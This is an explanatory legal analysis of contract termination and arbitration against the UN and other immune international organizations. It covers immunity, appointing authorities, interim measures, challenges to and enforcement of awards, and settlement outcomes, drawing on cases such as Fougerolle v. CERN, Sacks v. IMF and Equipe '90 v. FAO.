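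Under Article 21, a contractor must begin most arbitrations within three years of the breach. Nothing in the conditions pauses this deadline during settlement negotiations. Unpaid invoices may each have their own deadline, so if a contractor negotiates for years, its oldest claims could expire.

### Limits on what arbitrators may award

The arbitrators may not award punitive damages, which punish one party rather than compensate the other. This probably makes little difference to most contractors, since punitive damages are unusual in international commercial disputes. The limits on interest are more important.

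Unless the contract expressly provides otherwise, interest must be simple, not compound, and may not exceed LIBOR, a former benchmark for lending between banks. Most LIBOR rates ended after December 2021, and banks stopped setting the US dollar rate in June 2023. The secretariat of the UN climate convention has a version of the clause, reproduced by the International Law Commission, that adds a fallback to a US benchmark, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). Without that fallback, the parties may first have to argue about which rate replaces LIBOR.

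If the UN owed the network company $1 million for four years and the permitted rate was 5 per cent, simple interest would come to $200,000. If the company had borrowed the same amount at 10 per cent, compounded yearly, it would owe its bank about $464,000 in interest. The UN can usually wait longer than the contractor, so it has less reason to settle early.

Some UN bodies have stricter terms. The UNSSC form excludes interest on late payments. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) clause allows simple interest at SOFR, but none for the period before the award. It also bars damages for "indirect or consequential losses", so the parties could dispute whether lost profit from a cancelled contract is a direct loss.

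UNDP's clause also lets the arbitrators order a party to produce documents if both sides agree, or if the arbitrators consider the documents relevant and important to the outcome. This could help a contractor that wants to know why UNDP ended its contract, but no national court could enforce the order because UN archives are inviolable. When the arbitrators divide the costs, they must consider whether each side's document requests were reasonable, so a broad request can be expensive.

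### Which law governs the contract

The UN's standard contract relies on its own terms and "general principles of international commercial law", not on the national law that most companies would expect it to name. According to the UN's legal office, no national law applies to either the contract's substance or the arbitration procedure.

General principles are hard to look up, so arbitrators often need a written version. The best known is the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, which the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT) in Rome describes as a private "restatement" of general contract law. The Principles do not bind anyone automatically, but parties, courts and arbitrators have used them since 1994. UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)* explains that arbitrators can apply them because parties to an arbitration may generally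 choose "rules of law" that do not belong to any country.

The UN accepts that its arbitrators may turn to the Principles, depending on the issue. Reinisch mentions that arbitrators relied on them in a dispute with a Canadian company over transporting UN personnel. In another case, over supplies for a peacekeeping operation in Africa, the UN and a European company agreed during the arbitration to use both the Principles and the UN's convention on the international sale of goods, and then settled.

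The Principles might help a terminated contractor where the General Conditions leave a gap. They generally allow a party to end a contract for non-performance only if the failure is fundamental, which would help define the undefined word "cause". They also require good faith, so the network company could argue that the UN acted in bad faith if it used the sixty-day right merely to avoid a bill. But the company would be asking the arbitrators to restrict a right that the contract expressly grants, and general principles are more useful for interpreting a contract than for overriding it.

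The contractor gives up any protection that national contract law would have offered, such as a statutory rate of interest on late payments. Article 25 still requires the contractor to obey local employment, tax and safety rules, so it may owe its staff more notice or severance pay than the UN's payment covers.

### How the UN can promise arbitration and keep its immunity

Article 17, which immediately follows the arbitration clause, provides that "nothing in or relating to the Contract shall be deemed a waiver" of the UN's privileges and immunities. The two clauses look contradictory because one binds the UN to an award and the other preserves its immunity from any court that might enforce that award.

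The UN's immunity is logically compatible with arbitration. Immunity protects the UN from national courts, while arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement. The UN can therefore have a legal duty to arbitrate and to pay any award against it, even though no judge can compel it to do either.

The UN's legal office also maintains that UN arbitrations have no legal seat, meaning that no country's courts supervise them and no country's procedural law applies. The climate secretariat specifies in its contracts that "place of arbitration" means only the location of the hearings. On this reading, the company's agreement to meet in Geneva would give Swiss courts no role.

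Contractors can argue that this weakens the promise too much. In ordinary commercial arbitration, courts help when an arbitrator is missing, hear complaints about unfair procedure and enforce the award. A company may reasonably think it agreed to that kind of arbitration, particularly since the UN promised to be "bound" by the result. If courts can do none of these things, the company has to rely on the UN's willingness to honour its promise, even though a binding award is supposed to make that unnecessary.

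The contractor's argument reasonably describes the purpose of arbitration, but the text favors the UN. The UN's treaty requires an express waiver of immunity, and Article 17 expressly rules one out. Courts have mostly sided with international organizations even in less clear cases. Reinisch cites a 2008 decision in which Tanzania's Court of Appeal held that the Pan African Postal Union had not impliedly waived its immunity by including an arbitration clause in a building contract. In the Sacks case, the arbitration agreement reaffirmed the International Monetary Fund's immunity, much as Article 17 does for the UN.

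A reservation can preserve only the immunity an organization already has. ESA's treaty removes its immunity from enforcement of certain arbitration awards, and the arbitration exception in US law should apply to organizations that rely on the 1945 Act alone. If one of these organizations copied Article 17 into a contract, the clause should make little difference to a contractor with an award.

The UN also protects the two clauses from conflicting language elsewhere. Under the UNSSC form, the parties must interpret the whole contract, and every notice or receipt under it, consistently with Articles 16 and 17. Under Article 19 of the United Nations conditions, a supplier's own licence terms have no effect unless the head of the Procurement Division or another authorized official signs a formal amendment. So a software company suing the UN could not easily repeat OSS Nokalva's argument by pointing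 to a clause in its standard licence that selects New Jersey courts.

### Other organizations' terms and the contractor that runs a facility

Some organizations do accept national law. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague that administers arbitrations, chooses the law of New York in its contracts with outside parties. ESA's contracts must also name a governing law and a country for the arbitration. EUTELSAT, then an intergovernmental satellite operator, used the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce in a dispute with the manufacturer of one of its satellites. Under those rules, an institution administers the case, which can make it harder for one side to stall.

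These differences might not matter much to a company that sells office chairs, because it can claim its price and sell the remaining stock elsewhere. A contractor that runs a whole facility has far more to lose, because it may have hired hundreds of people for the site, signed long subcontracts and developed methods that its successor will need.

If such a contractor employed 300 people at an average cost of $8,000 a month, its monthly payroll would be $2.4 million. If employment law required three months' notice, the UN's sixty days' notice would leave a month of wages uncovered, even if the UN paid for full operations until the last day. A sudden funding cut could leave all three months uncovered. The General Conditions also provide no payment for making the site safe or training a successor, unless the UN orders that work as a service under the contract.

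An ESA-style arrangement would give this contractor a known body of law on questions such as lost profit, a court that could help if the arbitration stalled, and a way to enforce the award. These advantages alone would not increase what the organization owed. If a French- or German-law contract had the UN's payment clause, the contractor would still have to show why that clause should not limit its claim. For a facility operator, the wording on termination payments probably matters at least as much as the choice of law.

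A contractor can try to negotiate the termination clause. The UN's sixty-day right applies only "unless otherwise provided by the Contract", and in the UNSSC form the main contract takes priority over the General Conditions. A contractor with enough bargaining power could ask for a longer notice period, a schedule of wind-down costs, and payment for equipment it has not yet written off. The funding clause has no similar exception, so the main contract would have to override it explicitly. The form requires everything else to be consistent with the clauses on disputes and immunity, so the contractor will probably find it easier to negotiate a larger termination payment than access to a court.

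## Arbitration when one party is immune from the courts

Ordinary commercial arbitration relies on courts at four points. A judge can appoint an arbitrator when one side refuses to, enforce an urgent order from the arbitrators, cancel an award that they reached unfairly, and seize the loser's assets if the loser does not pay. Most arbitrations need none of this help, partly because both sides know it is available.

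An organization with full immunity can usually refuse to submit to any court involvement in an arbitration. A well-drafted contract can make up for most of the missing court help at the start of a case, but much less of it at the end.

### Starting the case

Suppose the network company's contract provides for three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. If the UN names nobody, the company has no tribunal to hear its claim. In a dispute with another business, it would ask a judge to appoint the missing arbitrator.

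A claimant called Boulois went to the Paris courts after UNESCO, the Paris-based UN agency for education and culture, refused to name an arbitrator under an arbitration clause it had signed. UNESCO said there was no dispute about the contract's performance. In 1997 the president of the Paris court of first instance rejected UNESCO's immunity defence and ordered it to name an arbitrator. The appeals court agreed in 1998.

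The appeals court reasoned that immunity did not release UNESCO from its duty to keep its agreements, and that only the arbitrators could decide whether there was a dispute (translated in Gaillard and Pingel-Lenuzza, 2002, *International Organisations and Immunity from Jurisdiction*). The judges added that accepting UNESCO's objection would leave Boulois with nobody to hear the claim, which would be a denial of justice and violate the European Convention on Human Rights.

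Gaillard and Pingel-Lenuzza approve of the result but think that the last reason, taken literally, goes too far, because it would remove an organization's immunity whenever a claimant had no other forum. They would prefer to say that an organization that agrees to arbitrate also gives up the right to use its immunity to obstruct the arbitration. This is a better basis for the decision because it affects only organizations that chose arbitration.

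Kahraman Sadikoglu, a Turkish businessman, had the opposite experience in New York. UNDP hired him in 2003 to clear 19 sunken ships from the harbour at Umm Qasr in Iraq. Fox News' *Contract dispute with United Nations could lead to end of diplomatic immunity* reports that he brought nine of his own ships and that officials who oversaw the port said he finished on time. He later sued UNDP for $150 million, alleging that it had not paid him and had failed to honour a 2008 settlement.

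UNDP refused to arbitrate and would not accept the court papers. Judge Kevin Castel let Sadikoglu serve them through notices in two newspapers, and one of Sadikoglu's lawyers predicted that hundreds of other contractors might soon be able to sue. But in 2011 Castel dismissed the petition to compel arbitration because UNDP shared the UN's immunity and had not expressly waived it.

The French judges gave most weight to the promise to arbitrate and the right to a hearing, while the American judge relied mainly on the UN's treaty, which requires an express waiver. A contractor with a UN body will probably get the American result, at least outside Europe. French law has become somewhat more helpful to contractors since *Boulois*. The Cour de cassation (2017), France's highest civil court, noted that a 2011 decree lets the president of the Paris court support an international arbitration when one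 party risks a denial of justice. The decree does not settle whether an organization can still claim immunity.

Organizations have also asked courts to stop arbitrations. The International Civil Aviation Organization did so in its dispute with Tripal Systems over an airport construction contract, arguing that its "absolute immunity from judicial process of every kind" also exempted it from the arbitration it had agreed to. Quebec's Superior Court refused in 1994 to declare it exempt.

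The International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body that tried to stabilize the price of tin, lost a similar case in New York in 1988, *International Tin Council v. Amalgamet Inc*. It had refused to honour three contracts to buy tin from Amalgamet. The judge found that the Council had no immunity under US law and had consented to arbitrate in New York.

These two decisions support the view that immunity from courts does not extend to arbitrators. They would not have helped Boulois or Sadikoglu, however, because a judge can refuse to stop an arbitration without ordering the organization to do anything, and the contractor still needs a way to get the tribunal appointed.

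### How an appointing authority replaces the judge

The simplest solution is an appointing authority, a person or institution that names an arbitrator when a party fails to do so. Under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, the network company would name its own arbitrator and give the UN 30 days to name another. If the UN did nothing, the authority would name the second arbitrator. If the contract named no authority and the parties could not agree on one within 30 days, the company could ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration to designate one.

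Once appointed, the tribunal can proceed even if the organization submits no defence, but the contractor must still prove its claim. If Sadikoglu's contract incorporated the UNCITRAL Rules, he would probably have done better to request the appointment of an arbitrator than to ask a judge to compel arbitration.

Appointing authorities also do jobs that might otherwise fall to a court. UNCITRAL's *Recommendations to assist arbitral institutions and other interested bodies* (2012) lists among them deciding challenges to arbitrators, replacing arbitrators and helping to set their fees. A contractor who thinks an arbitrator is biased can therefore challenge the arbitrator during the case without going to a judge.

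The procedure is well established. The Permanent Court of Arbitration had acted as appointing authority in 34 disputes involving 28 organizations by April 2023, according to its *Response to the questionnaire* (2023). Organizations also benefit from the procedure. In a case that ended in 1958, a transport company refused to help choose an arbitrator for its dispute with UNRWA, so UNRWA asked the International Chamber of Commerce to appoint one. The arbitrator decided in UNRWA's favour.

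A contractor has reason to check who the appointing authority is. An older UN clause, which Reinisch reproduces, let the president of the UN's staff tribunal choose the third arbitrator if the other two could not agree. A contractor might reasonably have wanted someone with less connection to the UN. The Permanent Court of Arbitration avoids this problem in its own contracts by naming the Netherlands Arbitration Institute.

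Even a good appointment procedure takes time, and the network company might not have a full tribunal until August. It could not begin arbitration until about 30 April, a month after its contract ended. If it named its arbitrator and proposed an appointing authority that day, the UN could hold off responding until 30 May, and the company could not ask for help before then. Someone would then have to designate the authority, the authority would have to choose the UN's arbitrator, and the two arbitrators would have another 30 days to choose a third.

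An appointing authority also cannot make an organization pay its share of the costs. Under the UNCITRAL Rules, the arbitrators may ask both sides for deposits. If one side does not pay, the other can cover the missing amount. If the amount remains unpaid, the arbitrators may suspend or end the case. A contractor might therefore have to finance the whole arbitration and ask the arbitrators to order repayment in the award.

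### Urgent orders

A contractor who has received a termination notice may need help long before the final award. Article 26 of the UNCITRAL Rules allows arbitrators to order temporary measures that require a party to maintain or restore the existing situation, avoid causing imminent harm, preserve assets that could pay a later award, or keep evidence.

To get most of these orders, a party must show that without the order it would suffer harm that money could not adequately repair, and that this harm substantially outweighs the harm the order would cause the other side. It must also have a reasonable possibility of winning the case.

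The network company would struggle to get an order keeping it in place under this test, because its main loss is its monthly fee, which the arbitrators can award later. It would have a stronger argument for an order to stop the UN from giving its monitoring software to a competitor, because the disclosure could not be undone. The UN would also have a strong argument if the company were withholding the network passwords, because UN offices might be unable to work. The test tends to favour the side facing an operational emergency, which will often be the organization.

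Arbitrators cannot enforce their own orders. Courts in many countries can help, but only against a party subject to their jurisdiction. If the organization has full immunity and does not waive it, these courts can help it enforce orders against the contractor but cannot help the contractor enforce orders against it.

| Order | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| The contractor must hand over passwords, software or equipment | A court where the contractor has its office or assets, if local law allows |
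| The organization must keep the contractor in place | No national court |
| The organization must return equipment that is on its premises | No national court |
| The organization must set money aside for a future award | No national court |

Arbitrators still have some influence over an organization that ignores an order. If the UN passed the software to a competitor despite an order not to, the arbitrators could consider the extra loss when calculating damages and make the UN pay more of the arbitration costs. These sanctions are useful only if the UN pays the eventual award, and they cannot restore the company's contract.

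The organization may not need an order to remove a contractor that works on its site. It can cancel the entry passes of the contractor's staff and bring in another company. The contractor then has to ask the arbitrators to reverse a replacement that has already happened.

The contractor's position is even harder before the tribunal is formed, because it cannot get interim measures from a court against an immune organization. The UNCITRAL Rules allow a party to ask a court for such measures during an arbitration, and businesses can often do this before the arbitrators are appointed. The organization could do the same in the contractor's home country, although going to court might expose it to a related counterclaim.

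Some other arbitration rules provide for an emergency arbitrator. Under its rules, the International Chamber of Commerce can normally appoint one within a few days to handle urgent requests. The UNCITRAL Rules have no such procedure, so a contractor who needs fast protection should ask for it in the contract. No court could enforce the emergency arbitrator's order against an immune organization either, but the contractor would at least have an independent decision to show the organization's managers and member states.

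### Challenging an award: *Fougerolle v. CERN*

Courts do not normally rehear a dispute that arbitrators have decided, but they can set an award aside for a serious defect, for example if the arbitrators had no jurisdiction, were biased or refused to hear one side. The best-known case on whether a contractor can seek to have an award set aside when the other party is an immune organization involved CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

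Groupement Fougerolle, a group of building companies, signed a construction contract with CERN on 23 February 1983. Any dispute was to go to a tribunal seated in Geneva. The group began arbitration on 25 May 1986 and asked for 430 million Swiss francs as a fair increase in the price of the work. On 27 December 1991, the arbitrators ordered CERN to pay 44,621,190 francs for the cost of speeding up construction, about a tenth of the claim. These facts come from the Swiss Federal Tribunal's *CERN's jurisdictional immunity despite arbitration clause*.

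The group had also claimed for work done by its subcontractors. The European Court of Human Rights' *Eiffage SA et autres c. Suisse* (2009) reproduces the arbitrators' conclusion that this part of the claim had to fail, because the subcontractors were not parties to the case and the group had no right to bring their claims for them.

The group asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal, the country's supreme court, to annul the award. CERN replied that it had absolute immunity from lawsuits in its host state. On 21 December 1992, the court agreed and declared the challenge inadmissible, without deciding whether the arbitrators had treated the subcontractors' claims correctly.

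The court's main reason was that an organization, unlike a state, does not give up immunity by accepting an arbitration clause. The court would protect the arbitration from any intervention by national judges unless the organization waived its immunity, its headquarters agreement provided otherwise, or the organization accepted that a national law would govern the arbitration. The court took this approach from the Swiss scholar Christian Dominicé, who had observed that major organizations never accept such a law in practice.

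The group then had the subcontractors transfer their claims to it and began a second arbitration on 30 August 1993. According to *Access to court and immunity of CERN under Article 6 ECHR*, the new tribunal decided four years later that it had no jurisdiction, because the arbitration clause in CERN's general conditions did not cover transferred claims. The group asked CERN for a third arbitration in September 1997, without success.

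More than eleven years after the first arbitration began, no tribunal had decided whether more money was due for the subcontracted work. One tribunal ruled that the claims belonged to the subcontractors, and another ruled that the group could not use the arbitration clause after acquiring them. Judicial review would have given the group a chance to show that one of these decisions was wrong, though a court might have agreed with both tribunals. A main contractor can reduce this risk by making the arbitration clause explicitly cover its subcontractors' claims.

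Gaillard and Pingel-Lenuzza find the 1992 ruling unconvincing. They argue that states that agree to arbitrate also accept the court proceedings that keep an arbitration working, and that the same should be true of organizations. In their view, choosing a seat is enough, because the parties are choosing a place whose courts supervise arbitrations. They also warn that under the Swiss approach an organization could agree to arbitrate and then refuse to name an arbitrator, as UNESCO had done.

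The argument about equality is the most persuasive. If an award treated CERN unfairly, CERN could waive its immunity and ask a court to annul it, but the contractor could not do the same. A building company seems unlikely to agree to this knowingly.

The Swiss court's approach fits better with treaties that require an express waiver. It also prevents the host state's judges from gaining influence over an organization through its arbitrations. But these considerations were weaker in this case because the organization had agreed to a seat in Geneva. They would be stronger for a UN contract, because the UN expressly preserves its immunity and denies that its arbitrations have a legal seat.

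An ESA contractor might have a stronger case under the third Swiss exception, because ESA's treaty requires arbitration to follow the procedure of the country where the arbitrators sit. ESA could reply that its treaty removes its immunity only for the enforcement of an award, not for an attempt to annul one.

### The Sacks case and ways to correct an award without a court

The US case *Leonard A. Sacks & Associates v. International Monetary Fund* (2022) raised the same problem. Sacks, a law firm, had negotiated settlements with builders who renovated the headquarters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington. It alleged that the IMF had calculated the firm's fee as $4,152,945 but paid only $2,369,000. The arbitrators awarded the firm $39,918.82 plus interest. The firm then told the court that the arbitrators had committed misconduct and miscalculated the award.

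The firm had a good argument that the organization had waived its immunity. The firm's contract adopted the rules of the American Arbitration Association, under which parties consent to a court entering judgment on an award. The US Supreme Court had relied on a similar rule in 2001, when it held that a Native American tribe had waived its immunity by signing a standard construction contract.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the argument "makes good sense" but found two important differences between the contracts. The tribe's contract expressly provided for a court judgment on the award and did not mention immunity. The IMF's had no such provision, and its arbitration clause repeated that arbitration was not a waiver of immunity.

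The IMF's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the IMF's immunity entitled it to ignore an arbitration award. The judges concluded that the arbitration clause did not bind the IMF to the result "in any meaningful legal sense". They accepted this because an experienced law firm had chosen to sign the contract. That reason is weaker for a small supplier with no real chance to negotiate, but the court did not limit its ruling to experienced lawyers.

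A contractor can still ask the arbitrators to fix certain mistakes. Under the UNCITRAL Rules, either party has 30 days to request the correction of a calculation or clerical error, an interpretation of the award, or a decision on a claim that the arbitrators overlooked. This would not help much if the tribunal were biased or had misunderstood its jurisdiction. The parties could also provide for an appeal to a second panel of arbitrators. This would not require a national court, but it would add cost and delay.

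Organizations sometimes dislike awards as well. In 1982, arbitrators decided Canvas and Leather's claim against UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, in a one-page award of a few paragraphs. In a legal note that Reinisch quotes, the UN complained that the award had completely ignored its legal arguments. This was one reason the UN stopped using the American Arbitration Association's procedure. The UN could protect itself by changing the arbitration clause in future contracts, but a company with only one contract has little use for that option.

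### Enforcing the award

If a company loses an arbitration against another company and does not pay, the winner can usually rely on the New York Convention of 1958. More than 170 states have joined this treaty, which requires their courts to recognize and enforce foreign arbitral awards, with limited exceptions. The winner can therefore try to collect from the loser's bank accounts in almost any major economy.

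According to Morrison Foerster's *English High Court Clarifies Sovereign Immunity*, the English High Court held that a state does not waive its immunity by ratifying the New York Convention. An international organization that never joined the Convention has at least as good an argument that it keeps its immunity.

Suppose arbitrators award the network company $3 million against the UN. The company faces the UN's immunity from jurisdiction when it asks a court to recognize the award, and the UN's immunity from execution when it tries to seize the money. If the UN wins $3 million instead, it can ask courts to enforce the award against the company's accounts, because the company has no immunity.

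The UN's own contract terms could make it harder for the UN to enforce an award against a company. The New York Convention mainly covers awards made in a state other than the one where enforcement is sought, and the UN maintains that its arbitrations have no legal seat. The company might therefore argue that the Convention does not cover the award. A court could well reject this argument if the hearings and the award were clearly connected to a particular country.

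Immunity from execution is usually wider for organizations than for states. A creditor can often seize a state's commercial property, but not property used for government purposes. Reinisch (2023), in *Arbitrating disputes with international organisations and some access to justice issues*, explains that organizations generally have immunity for all their assets and that most do not waive it. Creditors sometimes still try to freeze an organization's money, as the fuel supplier Supreme did with NATO funds in its dispute with SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe.

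Organizations nevertheless seem to pay most awards. Reinisch suggests that they want to avoid a reputation for breaking their promises, although he stresses that little information is available. He also points out that most arbitrations are confidential, which weakens this explanation. If nobody knows that an organization lost, refusing to pay may not damage its reputation.

A contractor could negotiate the right to publish an unpaid award or send it to the organization's member states. That should worry an organization that regularly needs bids from suppliers, but it would probably matter less to one that is about to close.

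### Treaty exceptions and the 2012 Rules

A treaty exception to immunity for arbitration awards is much more reliable. The European Space Agency has one, and so did the International Tin Council in its headquarters agreement with the United Kingdom. If a development bank's treaty protects its assets only until final judgment, the contractor can try to turn its award into a court judgment before pursuing those assets.

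If the organization's immunity has no such exception, the contractor may look for a waiver in the arbitration rules. An intergovernmental organization that agrees to arbitrate under the Permanent Court of Arbitration's 2012 Rules waives its immunity from jurisdiction for that dispute, but a waiver of immunity from execution must be explicit.

The first part of this rule could help a contractor who needs a court to support the arbitration or review the award. It is less helpful for collecting money, because a court might recognize the award but refuse to let the contractor seize funds from the organization's bank account.

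The D.C. Circuit's ruling in Sacks suggests that even the waiver of immunity from jurisdiction may fail if the contract expressly reserves immunity. The UN's lawyers also read its treaty as barring any waiver promised in advance.

A contractor that adopts these Rules should therefore remove any general reservation of immunity from the contract and add two short clauses, one letting courts support, review and recognize the award and the other letting the contractor seize specified assets. Under the ordinary reading of its treaty, the UN could not agree to the seizure clause. The IMF's treaty leaves more room for the clause on courts because it allows a waiver of immunity from judicial process in a contract.

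A bank guarantee may be easier to obtain than a waiver. The organization would pay a commercial bank to promise the contractor a fixed sum if the contractor won the arbitration. If the bank refused to pay, the contractor could sue it, because the bank has no immunity. Money in an account controlled by an independent agent could offer the same protection, provided the agreement made clear when the agent had to pay and that the money no longer belonged to the organization.

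### When the organization cannot pay

Even a clear exception to immunity does not get creditors paid if the organization lacks the money. The International Tin Council, which bought and stored tin to support its price, ran out of money in 1985, owing large debts to metal traders and banks. Several creditors obtained arbitration awards, which they could enforce in England under the headquarters agreement, but the Council did not have enough assets to pay them.

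The creditors first tried to have the Council treated as an insolvent company, and one of them asked the English High Court to wind it up. The judge refused in 1987, holding that the exception to immunity covered the enforcement of an award and that a winding-up went beyond enforcement.

Maclaine Watson, a metal trader, then asked the English courts to appoint a receiver, an independent person who would pursue any claims the Council had against its member states. If the members had a duty to fund the Council, the receiver might collect enough to pay the creditors. The courts refused this request too, because the claims depended on treaty relations between states, which English courts could not rule on.

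Other creditors sued the member states directly, arguing that governments that had created the Council and directed its business should pay its debts when it could not. In 1989, the House of Lords rejected all these claims. It held that the Council was a separate legal person and had signed the contracts itself, so its members were not liable for them. The governments later contributed to a settlement that covered part of the debts, although no judgment required them to.

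Arbitrators were more sympathetic to a contractor in the Westland Helicopters case. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had created the Arab Organization for Industrialization to build an arms industry. Westland, a British manufacturer, agreed to help it produce helicopters. The project collapsed after Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979 and the other three states withdrew their support.

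Westland began arbitration against the organization and all four states. In 1984, the arbitrators decided that the states could be liable. They reasoned that those who engage in economic transactions are generally responsible for the resulting obligations, and that nothing in the organization's founding documents excluded the states' liability.

The organization and Egypt challenged this decision in Geneva, and the Swiss courts rejected the arbitrators' reasoning. In 1988, the Swiss Federal Tribunal held that the organization was legally independent of its founders and had not signed contracts or arbitration clauses as their agent, so its signature did not bind them. The case shows the inequality that troubled Gaillard and Pingel-Lenuzza, because an organization could use the Swiss courts to attack a decision it disliked, but Groupement Fougerolle could not.

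The arbitrators' approach would protect contractors better, since it would discourage states from taking commercial risks through an underfunded organization. It would also make each member liable for contracts it might have opposed, and smaller states might refuse to join an organization on those terms. The English and Swiss courts both put the risk on the contractor unless the member states have agreed otherwise.

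A contractor worried about an organization's finances needs commitments from the member states themselves. One or more of them could guarantee the organization's payments, sign the arbitration clause and waive their own immunity from enforcement. A general promise in the organization's treaty that members will contribute to its budget gives much weaker protection, because the contractor may be unable to enforce it.

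## What contractors have recovered after termination

Contractors with a claim against an international organization usually settle it privately, and at the UN they have settled for far less than they asked. Few claims end in an award, and most awards are not public. The two best-documented termination cases involve the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). One contractor recovered about 15 per cent of its claim, and the other less than 1 per cent.

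### The number of known cases

The UN has told the International Law Commission that confidentiality limits it to generic information about its arbitrations. Outsiders usually learn of a case when one side goes to a national court, a legal publisher prints the award, or the organization reports it to its member states. Even old awards can be hard to find. Reinisch notes that the 1938 award in the League of Nations' arbitration with the builders of its Geneva headquarters is unpublished.

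Commercial suppliers began about 40 arbitrations against the UN over roughly two decades from the late 1990s, according to *Responsibility of International Organizations* (de Serpa Soares, 2022), a series of lectures by the UN's Legal Counsel. About a quarter ended in an award, and the parties settled the others during the proceedings. This is the best overall count available, but it covers only cases that the UN's central legal office defended, so the total for all UN bodies is probably higher.

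Arbitration used to be even rarer. In 1988, UN lawyers reported only two commercial arbitrations in the previous ten years. De Serpa Soares links the later cases to the growth of peacekeeping.

Other organizations vary widely in how often they arbitrate. UNDP reported four arbitrations in 15 years, all with vendors, and said it aims to avoid arbitration. UNOPS seems to use arbitration routinely and sometimes brings claims of its own. The Common Fund for Commodities, which finances commodity projects, had never used arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has administered about fifty cases involving international organizations. Nearly all were arbitrations, but some concern employees.

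Reinisch also lists awards in other kinds of commercial dispute. Most concern payment or the quality of goods, not termination.

| Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A contractor wanted extra payment from FAO for a survey of water resources around Lake Chad (1972) | The arbitrator dismissed the claim |
| FAO had bought electrical equipment that was damaged during shipment (1986) | The arbitrator held the seller largely responsible |
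| An African company claimed money under a service contract with an unnamed organization (1997) | The company reportedly won a large part of its claim |
| The satellite operator EUTELSAT claimed damages from a manufacturer for a delayed launch (2001) | EUTELSAT lost |
| A landlord claimed unpaid rent from the International Fund for Agricultural Development (2010) | The landlord won the outstanding rent |

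These cases are too few and too different to give a success rate, but they show that private parties sometimes win. For example, arbitrators reportedly ordered UNESCO to pay Boulois two million French francs.

### Settlements at 8 per cent of the claim

Between 2015 and 2018, the UN's legal office worked on claims totalling $103.50 million that settled for $8.23 million, or about 8 per cent. De Serpa Soares says this saved the UN about $95.3 million, but that assumes the UN would otherwise have paid every claim in full, which seems very unlikely.

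The percentage may be so low because contractors ask for much more than the UN owes them, either overestimating their losses or expecting to bargain. Or they may have good claims but accept whatever the UN offers because they can't afford a long arbitration. Both probably happen, but nobody can tell from the totals how often.

A few very large claims could also distort the average. If one supplier had claimed $60 million and eventually accepted nothing, for example, the others would have recovered $8.23 million of $43.5 million, or about 19 per cent. The published figures don't separate termination claims from others, and they leave out contractors who gave up without a settlement or never made a claim. To judge whether the settlements were fair, one would need to know at least how much of each claim was for unpaid invoices for work the UN had accepted.

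### *Equipe '90 v. FAO*

Equipe '90, an Italian company, had maintained FAO's headquarters in Rome since 1992. Its third contract ran from January 1998 to December 2000. According to FAO's *Arbitration Award between Equipe `90 S.r.l. and the Food and Agriculture Organization* (2002), a review in 1998 found that, under the second contract, FAO had paid the company for work that nobody had done. A British chartered surveyor confirmed this.

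The FAO official who had ordered the work and certified it as complete also administered the contract. His wife and Equipe '90's manager were business associates in another company. FAO's lawyers thought this connection alone was not sufficient reason to end the contract.

FAO terminated the contract on 17 December 1998, with two years left to run, although the contract had no clause allowing it to do so. FAO's service contracts had once allowed termination on notice, but FAO dropped that clause when it switched to fixed terms with regular tenders, as its internal auditor had recommended. It therefore argued that Equipe '90 had violated a basic duty of good faith and that the two sides could no longer work together.

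Equipe '90 requested arbitration almost a year later. It wanted 2 billion lire for lost income, 90 million for projects it said it had prepared at FAO's request, about 19 million that FAO had deducted for the disputed work, and compensation for damage to its reputation. FAO estimated the total at over 2.5 billion lire, or about €1.3 million.

Equipe '90 had insisted for months that it had done the work. During the arbitration it admitted that it had not, but said that its relationship with FAO was informal and that the paperwork for one job sometimes covered another. FAO denied this. The company's better legal argument was that misconduct under an expired contract could not justify ending the current one.

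Because the contract excluded every national legal system, the arbitrators applied the UNIDROIT Principles and decided to fill any gaps with Italian rules on public contracts. They found that nothing in the Principles allowed FAO to terminate, because the breach concerned the earlier contract.

Article 1671 of the Italian Civil Code lets a customer withdraw from a contract after work has begun if it compensates the contractor for its expenses, completed work and lost profit. On 4 December 2001, the arbitrators held that FAO had validly ended the contract on this basis, so it owed the contractor compensation.

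Reinisch correctly says that the tribunal upheld the termination as justified, but FAO still had to pay much as if it had terminated for convenience. Although FAO had good reason to distrust the company, its contract gave it no right to act on that distrust, so it owed lost profit.

To calculate the payment, the arbitrators assumed that Equipe '90 would have received another 2.5 billion lire of work in 1999 and 2000. They allowed 5 per cent of this for expenses and 10 per cent for lost profit. The company therefore received 375 million lire, about €194,000, plus interest. The arbitrators rejected its other claims.

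If arbitrators applied the same percentages to the network company, which lost $8 million in future revenue, they would award it $1.2 million. Under the UN's General Conditions, the company would probably get none of that amount.

FAO soon gave itself similar protection by putting a right to terminate on notice in all its service contracts. Contractors complained that this clause conflicted with a fixed end date. With sixty days' notice, Equipe '90 would have had about 208 million lire of further work. At the tribunal's combined rate of 15 per cent, that work would have been worth about 31 million lire to the company, a twelfth of what it won.

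### *Granuco v. FAO*

Granuco, a Beirut-based company, agreed in July 2001 to supply 5,560 tonnes of poultry feed concentrate to northern Iraq. FAO was buying it for the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods. According to FAO's *Permanent Court of Arbitration Case No. AA286* (2009), Granuco missed the delivery date of 18 October 2001 and several later dates it had promised. By the end of 2002 it had shipped only about 1,670 tonnes.

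Inspectors found that the protein in the first shipment was all fishmeal, though half should have been poultry waste, and that the second shipment contained bacteria, fungi and indigestible scraps. Granuco disputed the results, but a laboratory it chose found hair and blood-meal, which the contract prohibited. FAO cancelled the rest of the order on 4 February 2003 because it was long overdue.

FAO also refused to pay for the second shipment. Some of the rejected feed was then distributed in Iraq because of a misunderstanding. FAO agreed to pay both invoices but maintained that the feed was defective.

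Granuco gave notice of arbitration in May 2004 and then did nothing for about three years. When it resumed the case in 2007, it asked for $4,434,107.88 for cancelled orders, $3 million for lost profit and damage to its reputation, and €112,637.26 for other costs.

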